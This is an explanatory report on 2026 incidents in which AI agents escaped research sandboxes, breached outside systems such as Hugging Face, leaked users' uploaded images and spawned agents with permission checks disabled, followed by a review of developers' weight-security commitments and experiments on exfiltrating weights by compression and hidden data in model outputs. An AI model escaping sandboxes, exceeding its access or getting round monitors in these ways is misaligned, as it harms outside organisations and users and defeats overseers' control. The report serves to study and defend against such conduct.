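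OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning and actions and flags signs of trouble. OpenAI ran the monitor on records of an attack the company already understood, and had improved its monitoring for those kinds of behaviour during the investigation. If the current version includes those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had already been adjusted to catch. The monitor may still be useful, but a new kind of attack would be a fairer test.

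Anthropic deliberately created a model that was more likely to misbehave by training it in 80 environments where earlier models had been able to earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the incidents at OpenAI and the UK institute, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested did so to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely. It is weaker evidence that the publicly available models are unlikely to attack real systems, because another AI model simulated the systems they interacted with, and Claude models had already broken into real systems that year.

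### What the developers stopped and restarted

Both companies halted some of their work. Most of the dates below come from their own August posts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) gives the length of OpenAI's August pause, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) covers the restart of its largest run, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) covers OpenAI's September pause.

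| Developer | What stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym tests | 20 July | OpenAI's August report mentions no restart |
| OpenAI | All training and use of the research prototype and models derived from it | 25 July | OpenAI locked the models away |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Announced 18 August | The pause lasted two weeks |
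| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold through most of August | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | By 25 September | To resume once OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Running again by 31 August |
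| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly, after the July incidents | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | For several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and an "environment" is the task together with its tools and scoring. These pauses set developers back, since this is how they make models better at long tasks. But each pause covered only particular tests, models or kinds of training, and OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after telling the public that it was on hold.

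On 20 July, OpenAI responded immediately by cutting its research sandboxes off from all outside networks and removing the software service the agents had exploited. For the longer term, it requires high-risk code written by a model to run inside its own virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not open a path to the internet. It is also restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach, because the July escape relied on a sandbox without internet access being able to use a service that had it. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, prompted some of the same work, along with tighter control over access to model weights.

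For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing with tools. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers every use with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff linked the alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue.

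The August report lists many of these measures under the heading "Changes made", but several were unfinished. OpenAI was still developing both its tool for halting tests across the company and a system to end a test when nobody answered an alert. Some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, while other work was waiting for upgrades.

Anthropic added a classifier that blocks an agent's action if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Some high-risk training environments were still paused on 31 August, awaiting manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, but it found no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

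Anthropic asked outside testers to take several precautions before it would resume. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each test. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, tell it plainly what it may not touch, and monitor it throughout. They should also confirm that every task can be solved, which takes much less work than rebuilding a network and might have removed much of the agents' reason for going to Hugging Face.

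Practitioners disagree about how new the problem is. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes mostly familiar lessons, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and using short-lived credentials. It identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Researchers cited by Axios in September thought that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July incidents give some support to both views. Ordinary precautions would have closed several of the routes the agents used, but the agents also found previously unknown flaws, including a new way out within days of OpenAI's repair.

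### New escapes and old logs

On 20 September, weeks after the August measures, an agent escaped its sandbox during an OpenAI training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's report on California's complaint against the company. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this account. If it is right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but still took longer to stop one than its 30-minute rule for severe alerts would allow.

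The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September training pause to this escape. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI was dealing with both incidents at the time, so the pause may have had more than one cause.

By then, OpenAI was searching its older records for incidents it had missed. newmoney's *AI agents*, a Greek report from October, put the material at 50 petabytes (about 50 million gigabytes) and the cost of searching it at more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI uses AI for most of the reading. The search found that agents had obtained unpublished bushfire data from a New South Wales government website in June. The website was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice, after others including the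 Medicare statistics portal.

Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish report, describes how research agents also took 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside hosting sites, where anyone with the direct link could open them. OpenAI got most of the images removed, but it could not warn the people who had uploaded them because it had stripped out the information that linked the images to their accounts.

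OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). newmoney reports that OpenAI prefers to send a notice whenever its agents' activity points to a possible security gap, even if the information they reached may have been public, so a notice does not mean that agents broke in.

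California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported losing control of its agents 27 times during testing, but told the attorney general's office that it had happened more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, which may be true but doesn't explain the gap between the two figures.

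The three totals measure different things. One loss of control may affect several organisations or none, and most of the 80 may have involved no successful attack. The larger figure is still informative, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its failures to an investigator. In mid-November, the company's public list covered about a third of these failures.

Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting, cites one source as saying that OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The search of the old logs was still running in October, and OpenAI expected it to reveal more incidents, some of them months old. On 3 November OpenAI announced another internal security drive, in which outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would use its models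 to look for weaknesses.

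## Developers' own accounts of how they protect model weights

Almost everything the public knows about how model weights are protected comes from the companies that hold them. The companies describe their security in safety frameworks (published policies that tie levels of model capability to required safeguards), risk reports and blog posts. These documents show what a company intends, which controls it names and which weaknesses it admits, but not whether the controls would stop a real thief, since a control can have undisclosed exceptions.

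### What each control does

To steal model weights, a thief has to get into the company, reach the systems that hold the weights and move the file out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides the possible routes into six: staff devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins and coercion, cloud systems, expanding limited access, and moving the data out. Each of the main controls blocks one or two of these routes.

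A software allowlist lets only approved programs run on staff machines, so a malicious program won't start even if a criminal tricks an employee into opening it. Anthropic claims only that its allowlist, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, blocks less sophisticated malware. An attacker can still get past an allowlist by misusing an approved program or exploiting a flaw in one.

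Other controls limit what intruders can do with stolen passwords and keys, which they relied on in several of the known break-ins. Anthropic requires staff to log in from an approved device with a physical security key. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail if requested from outside approved network locations.

Change management governs who may alter important code. Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security software, a cryptographic signature on each change to prove who submitted it, and a named team responsible for the most critical parts. These controls make it harder for an attacker to insert a back door through a supplier or a hijacked staff account. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time but is awkward,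 because developers now have to treat their own models as possible intruders.

Two-party authorisation prevents anyone from opening or copying the weights alone. An Anthropic employee who needs them must present a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This stops a lone insider or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, but it fails if two employees work together or if the second person approves requests without reading them.

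Anthropic has seen that kind of inattention in a different review process. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described how staff check commands before the company's coding agent runs them. The check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost nothing the staff review is malicious. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention. A second gap is harder to close because the approval rule applies to people, while the servers that answer customers have to load the weights without approval, so an attacker who controls one of those servers may not need it either.

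Compartmented access limits employees to what their jobs require and divides the network, so that an intruder in one part can't easily move to another. It would have made Linwei Ding's theft from Google harder, because thousands of employees could open the files he copied. It is weakest against the small group of people who need the weights, and it can slow research by keeping colleagues from seeing one another's work.

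Encryption stops anyone without the key from reading weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect the copy in its memory. Some newer chips keep that copy encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. This technique, called confidential computing, is meant to keep the weights from people who control or can physically reach the machine, such as data-centre staff.

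An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet. A remote attacker can't directly reach the weights or copy them out, so a thief needs an insider or some way of carrying data across the gap. Isolation is probably the strongest of these controls and also the most disruptive, because researchers lose their usual online tools and the developer has to open the network in some way before customers can use a model.

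An egress bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, while keeping those systems connected for normal work. Text answers take up little space, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a thief must either wait a long time or cause a conspicuous rise in traffic. In 2025, Anthropic singled out these limits as the control most specific to protecting weights. It expects them to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

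Bandwidth limits are one of the few controls that could still work against a state-backed team after other defenses have failed, provided someone notices the traffic and reacts in time. They do little to prevent the theft of know-how, which takes up hardly any space. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. In May 2025 it still called the limits preliminary.

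### What ASL-3 covers and leaves out

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 Security Standard from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), when it released Claude Opus 4 that month. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed this level of protection. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights". It added more than 100 controls to an existing baseline.

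Anthropic's standard covered attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

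ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Unlike ASL-3, SL3 covers threats from insiders with real access, so a developer could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Anthropic said at the time that it left out states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is a fair argument about weapons, since a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. It is weaker for a state that wants a leading model for cyber operations or its own AI research, and weaker still for insiders, who could sell the weights to someone who does need the help.

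On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. The timing suggests that the company might not have met the earlier requirement, although it may simply have learned what it could honestly promise while preparing the controls. Anyone who relied on the earlier policy would have expected more protection than Anthropic later claimed to provide.

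Anthropic's evidence that it met the standard was largely a list of controls. It had expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees on security and reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements. The company also held several common certifications, such as ISO 27001, which show that an organisation manages security in an orderly way but not that a skilled team has tried and failed to steal the weights. Anthropic pays testers to simulate attacks but did not report their results, which would be much better evidence. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so the controls had known gaps when the standard took effect.

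### The argument over cloud partners

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promises to withstand corporate espionage teams (Habryka, 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*). Anthropic keeps copies of Claude's weights in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could physically reach the machines, adjust the access records and extract the weights, so Anthropic's security is at most as good as that of its hosts.

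Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised to do, though he didn't think it had been especially reckless. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He later told Habryka that the 14 May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

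Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a fuller version of that second answer. He argued that "insider" naturally includes people at partner companies who have authorised access, so the policy didn't cover the attack Habryka described. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. He believed Anthropic was well protected against people at partner companies who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, though he added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details.

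Habryka thought this reading of the word was too broad. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disputed this, saying that more of the people who fell under the definition would be inside Anthropic than at partners.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. Few readers would take "insider" to include an executive at a rival company, and the written definition refers to access to systems that process the weights, which is broader than authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky conceded that he didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way.

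The alleged breach is harder to establish because it depends on how difficult it would be to extract the weights from a partner's machines. In its 2025 account of ASL-3, Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider protections, audit logs and access approval. This supports Clinton's statement that the cloud environments were not exempt, but Anthropic doesn't explain there how it would detect a partner that falsified its records.

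Executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft also seem unlikely to order a theft of model weights, since discovery would bring criminal charges and drive away customers. An ordinary employee or an outside intruder at one of the data centres is a more plausible threat. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it expected protecting weights to get harder, partly because it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security was unevenly developed.

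### What Anthropic kept, dropped and admitted in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3 dropped that commitment, along with the detailed lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid. It kept the ASL-3 label, the goal of being highly protected against most attackers, and the main exclusions.

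Karnofsky had already suggested in the exchange with Habryka that so much detail was probably a mistake. Some of it may have been, since a fixed list can oblige a company to spend money on the wrong defence. But outsiders now have less to hold Anthropic to, because "highly protected" is a matter of judgement and harder to check than a list of controls.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and has been more candid in them than in the policy. The February report lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits, second-person approval and the allowlist. Its appendix on weight security repeats the definition of sophisticated insiders but leaves unclear whether that definition includes a cloud provider's staff.

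Anthropic's explanation for the exclusions had changed, however. In 2025, it excluded states because protecting that model against them seemed unnecessary. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and against states with novel attack methods "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, it added that no frontier developer met that standard. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so this claim is weaker evidence than its admission about its own.

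This gap matters more as the models improve. According to ai.rud.is, by August Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5 to invited users and had released Fable 5, which has identical weights, with classifiers that block a broader range of requests. Neither precaution would restrict anyone who stole the weights, and Anthropic was still protecting them under a standard that was not designed to stop a determined state.

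Anthropic gave two other reasons why protecting weights will get harder. First, models are improving faster than defences mature, so attackers may become too capable for defenders to stop reliably. Second, stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to copy a model's abilities through ordinary accounts, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive. A developer that tightens control over customers may therefore need to spend more on protecting the weights.

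The August report names the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them to keep the details from attackers. It didn't identify the six. The February list had one visible redaction, in a note on second-person approval. The increase could mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses or was documenting them more thoroughly.

The August report also describes an internal incident involving AI agents. An employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the incident. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since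 added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its later monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

The incident involved deleted jobs rather than stolen weights, but it shows how strong controls can miss activity outside their scope. thezvi was unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that it could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. He doubted the company's monitoring partly because Anthropic had not noticed its models' unintended internet access during cyber tests until it searched its old records.

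Outsiders have examined parts of this work. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low. The review didn't cover weight security, but it shows that a qualified outsider with access to non-public material can disagree with a company's assessment of itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't, according to thezvi.

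Progress towards isolated networks has been slow. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that initial discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It moved the deadline for a first study from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general improvements. In October, it announced that it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and tested how much they would slow its work. It had not focused on equally strong physical protection. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

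The roadmap also sets a target of completing a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October, Anthropic added physical security to this goal because it is building more of its own data centres. It also thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, a model that states would badly want to steal could exist for several months before Anthropic reaches its security target.

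### OpenAI from 2024 to Astra

In May 2024, OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six areas of work, including chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the processor, networks that could run disconnected from the internet, stronger physical security at data centres, and audits designed for AI. Much of this was an agenda for the industry, and some of the hardware didn't yet exist in the form OpenAI wanted. A second post in June described controls already in use on OpenAI's research systems. Access to sensitive resources such as weights could require approval from more than one person, and the systems could connect only to approved internet destinations.

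In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security further. It had sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had built the model partly by distilling OpenAI's. OpenAI kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them, and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. It also divided staff into "tents", so that employees could discuss a sensitive project only with others cleared for it.

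These measures covered more than weights. The tents protect know-how, and would have been useful in 2023, when an intruder read technical discussions on OpenAI's internal forum. None of the reported measures would have prevented distillation, which uses outputs that customers receive legitimately. The newspaper's account is good evidence that OpenAI changed its policy, but weaker evidence of how consistently the company applied it, because the newspaper relied partly on unnamed sources.

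OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security requirements to a model's capabilities. The April 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the highest capability level, "Critical", until it had specified the safeguards and security controls the model would need. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the controls OpenAI was putting in place. The company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

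The announcement didn't explain what the enhanced protections were or which attackers they should stop. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had strengthened the isolation, network controls and monitoring of its training systems, but it gave no further details about weights. Isolation that contains an agent also closes some routes by which weights could leave, so this work probably helped protect against human thieves too.

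In judging whether to release Astra, OpenAI considered the risks that malicious people would use the model and that the model would take unauthorised actions. It addressed these risks with refusals, classifiers and monitors that stop suspicious activity. None of these safeguards would work reliably if someone stole the weights, so the case for releasing Astra depends on the security of the weights, which OpenAI has barely described.

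### Commitments at the other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most explicit about how security should increase with capability. Its third version, published in September 2025, uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly security level 2 (SL2) for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that could substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.

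Because Google uses a public scale, readers can look up which attackers it has in mind. Its standard differs greatly from Anthropic's. SL2 is meant to stop professional opportunists, while Anthropic's standard for a similar weapons risk is meant to stop organised crime and corporate spies. Google's levels are recommendations, and it argues that such protection is much less valuable if other developers of equally capable models don't adopt it. That is true of any single company's defences, but every company could use the argument to justify delaying its own.

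In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft expects models that reach its "high" risk level to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For "critical" models, it expects to need hardened workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, but it acknowledges that such security needs further work. In its own framework from the same month, Amazon promises stronger measures against unauthorised access to weights when a model crosses a critical threshold. Amazon describes the controls it already uses in its cloud, such as encryption and restricted access, but does not specify how capable an attacker they should stop.

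Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, the company gives only a core research team access to a high-risk model and protects the model against hacking and exfiltration. For a critical model, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the weights as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition leaves Meta a lot of discretion. In its framework of August 2025, xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. This is close to Anthropic's aim, but xAI published far less about how it would achieve that level of security.

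| Developer | Commitment on weights | Attacker named | Date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected" against most attempts at theft | Most non-state attackers and basic insiders; targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders excluded | May 2025, kept in February 2026 | Audits of the design, certifications and simulated attacks; no detailed results published |
| OpenAI | Enhanced protection and encryption for Astra | None | August 2026 | None announced for weights |
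| Google DeepMind | Recommended security from SL2 to SL4, depending on capability | Those in RAND's scale, from professional opportunists to standard state operations | September 2025 | None announced for the levels |
| Microsoft | Stronger security at "high" and "critical" risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at "high" | February 2025 | Outside attack simulations where appropriate |
| Amazon | Stronger security above critical thresholds | No specific group | February 2025 | NCC Group's 2023 review of part of its cloud |
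| Meta | Restricted access and protection against theft, depending on risk | No specific group | February 2025 | None announced for weights |
| xAI | Security sufficient to prevent theft | Motivated non-state attackers | August 2025 | None announced for weights |

Only Google's framework sets a security level designed to defend against leading state-backed groups, and only for a model that can automate AI research. A company that wrote its commitment in early 2025 was thinking about much weaker models than today's, and may have since updated its defences without describing the changes.

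Amazon's outside check is the only one in the table with a detailed public report, and it bears on Habryka's argument. NCC Group, a British security company, reviewed the design of Nitro, the system that separates customers' virtual machines from Amazon's own staff. It found no gaps that undermined Amazon's security claims, including the claim that Amazon's operators have no ordinary way to log in and read a customer's data. This is good evidence against casual snooping by employees. But the review covered only the design, and NCC Group did not test whether a company with physical control of the building could get the weights out of its own machines.

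## Experiments and calculations on stopping weight theft

Researchers can test some of these controls without relying on a developer's account. Since late 2025, several groups have estimated how fast a thief could move weights out of a data centre and tested ways to slow the theft or spoil the stolen copy. They used open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Why the size of the file helps the defender

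The bandwidth limits Anthropic introduced in 2025 rely on how long it takes to move a file as large as a leading model's weights.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 2.3 days to copy it out. If the defender limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying takes about 231 days, which gives the defender more time to notice. But if the thief first compresses the file to a tenth of its size, the two times fall to about 5.6 hours and 23 days. The defender would then have to cut the limit to 10 kilobytes a second to get back to 231 days.

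The limit also has to apply to the combined outgoing traffic from all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how 10,000 servers could each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server sent 100 kilobytes a second, together they would send a gigabyte a second and finish in about 33 minutes.

No developer that serves customers can set the limit to zero. Images, speech and video need far more bandwidth than text, so a limit that suits a text-only service would be too low for one that generates video.

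### How far a thief could shrink the weights

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size, but the compressed model must still run quickly. A thief without that constraint can compress the model much further, then repair the damage after the theft with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how much smaller this could make the file. The paper reports full tests of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

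| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | About 8 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | About 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | About 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | About 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | About 7 times | 61.2% |
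| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | About 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam when compressed about 14-fold, but it also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the exam score understates the damage. The larger model lost 22 points at a milder compression. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, which may explain the difference.

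Brown and colleagues claim in their summary that thieves could compress model weights 16 to 100 times with minimal loss. The results in the table support only the bottom of that range, and only for the smaller model. The evidence for the top comes from a test of Llama-3-70B, in which the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 160 times compression. The researchers lacked the resources to run the full evaluation of whether that model still worked. By the same kind of measurement, larger models seem easier to compress, which would be bad news for frontier developers if it also holds for a model's abilities.

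To estimate the effect on theft, the study considers an intruder who already controls the servers of a model like GPT-4, assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters. The developer limits and inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Suppose the thief controls 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text and one image a day, and a tenth of that data can carry stolen weights. By the study's formula, stealing the full file would then take about 118 days, and stealing one compressed 32 times would take under four. If the service produces only text, the full file would take about 6,000 days and the compressed one about 188.

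These estimates favour the thief in some ways. The 32-fold compression is higher than any in the table, although with 14-fold compression the 118-day theft would still take only about eight days. The figure of 200,000 accounts is the study's upper limit, and with 2,000 every theft would take 100 times longer. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's own machines, which might reveal the theft.

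The study assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. At that rate, even the 118-day theft would succeed about 89% of the time, so compression hardly matters. If the daily chance were 5%, the thief would almost never get the full file out but would get the compressed one out about 83% of the time. Compression therefore hurts developers with fairly good monitoring most, because it leaves them less time to notice the theft. They should set their limits for a file much smaller than the one they store. Brown and colleagues also suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send images and speech to customers, so that the first group needs much less bandwidth.

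The researchers tried three further defences. The first trains the model so that its weights are harder to compress, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder, which would add at most a couple of days to a 23-day theft. The second keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found a way to undo much of the rearrangement and easily restored one layer of a small model. Restoring the whole model at once was much harder, but they still concluded that this defence was not enough on its own.

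The researchers preferred the third defence, a watermark that records in the weights when and where a copy was in use. It takes about a tenth of a second to add and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since the thief in the same study used at least 50 million tokens to repair the weights after heavy compression. The researchers report no test of the watermark under those conditions or against a thief who tries to remove it. The developer needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the watermark, so it could help trace a file that someone posts online, as happened to Mistral, but would do little about a state that keeps the file secret.

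### Checking answers for hidden data

If a thief has to hide weights in a model's answers, the developer can check those answers for signs of theft. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server can repeat a sample of requests with the same seed, and any tokens that differ may be carrying stolen data. But rounding differences between computers also change some tokens, and a careful thief can hide data among these harmless mismatches.

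Rinberg and colleagues reported that on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, their check left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity for hidden data. For a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, stealing the weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which could mean a hundredfold difference in how many harmless results staff have to review. The method also requires that the thief cannot reach the second server or the records it checks.

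A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested a rule that uses the check to raise an alarm at the first token rated "dangerous". On four open models, the rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of harmless streams of answers and never caught the simpler of two test attacks. The earlier paper had left developers to decide when to raise an alarm, so this result counts only against that rule. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

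The new paper's own monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the simpler attack on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. It did worse against a thief who knew the seed, reliably catching the faster leaks on two of the models within 250 answers but almost nothing on the other two.

The leaks it missed were very slow. One leak on Qwen3-30B that the monitor never caught carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief would need more than 500 trillion tokens to take the 2-terabyte file, or more than 50 trillion after compressing it tenfold. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key, however, would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few dozen answers. The method could therefore make stealing weights impractically slow while still letting out secrets that help the thief in other ways.

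The monitor raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the researchers drew all their harmless test streams for each model from the same 250 answers. A developer would also have to set up the monitor on a server it knew was clean, and might have to repeat this whenever its software or customers' requests changed. Both test attacks used extra data about token probabilities, which Anthropic's interface doesn't provide. Withholding that data would block these versions of the attacks, though a slower attack might work without it.

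### Protecting the copy in memory

Attackers can also steal weights without extracting them through the model's answers. Someone with access to a data centre might copy them from the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, or intercept them on their way to the chip. Weights are usually stored in long, orderly blocks, so even a raw copy is fairly easy to reassemble.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) tested CloakLM, software that scatters the blocks and shuffles their loading order. It also fills spare capacity on the connection to the chip with harmless traffic, which slows anyone copying the memory over that connection. CloakLM assumes that the developer's own software has not been compromised and that the attacker reads memory or traffic from outside it. It therefore offers no protection against the intruder in the previous two experiments, who already controls the server.

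The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In the two configurations for which they report the memory layout, it cut the share of memory in orderly blocks from over 90% to under 3%. Without CloakLM, they could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of weights from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. They had no equipment for intercepting the connection, so they simulated that attack on a small classifier. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%.

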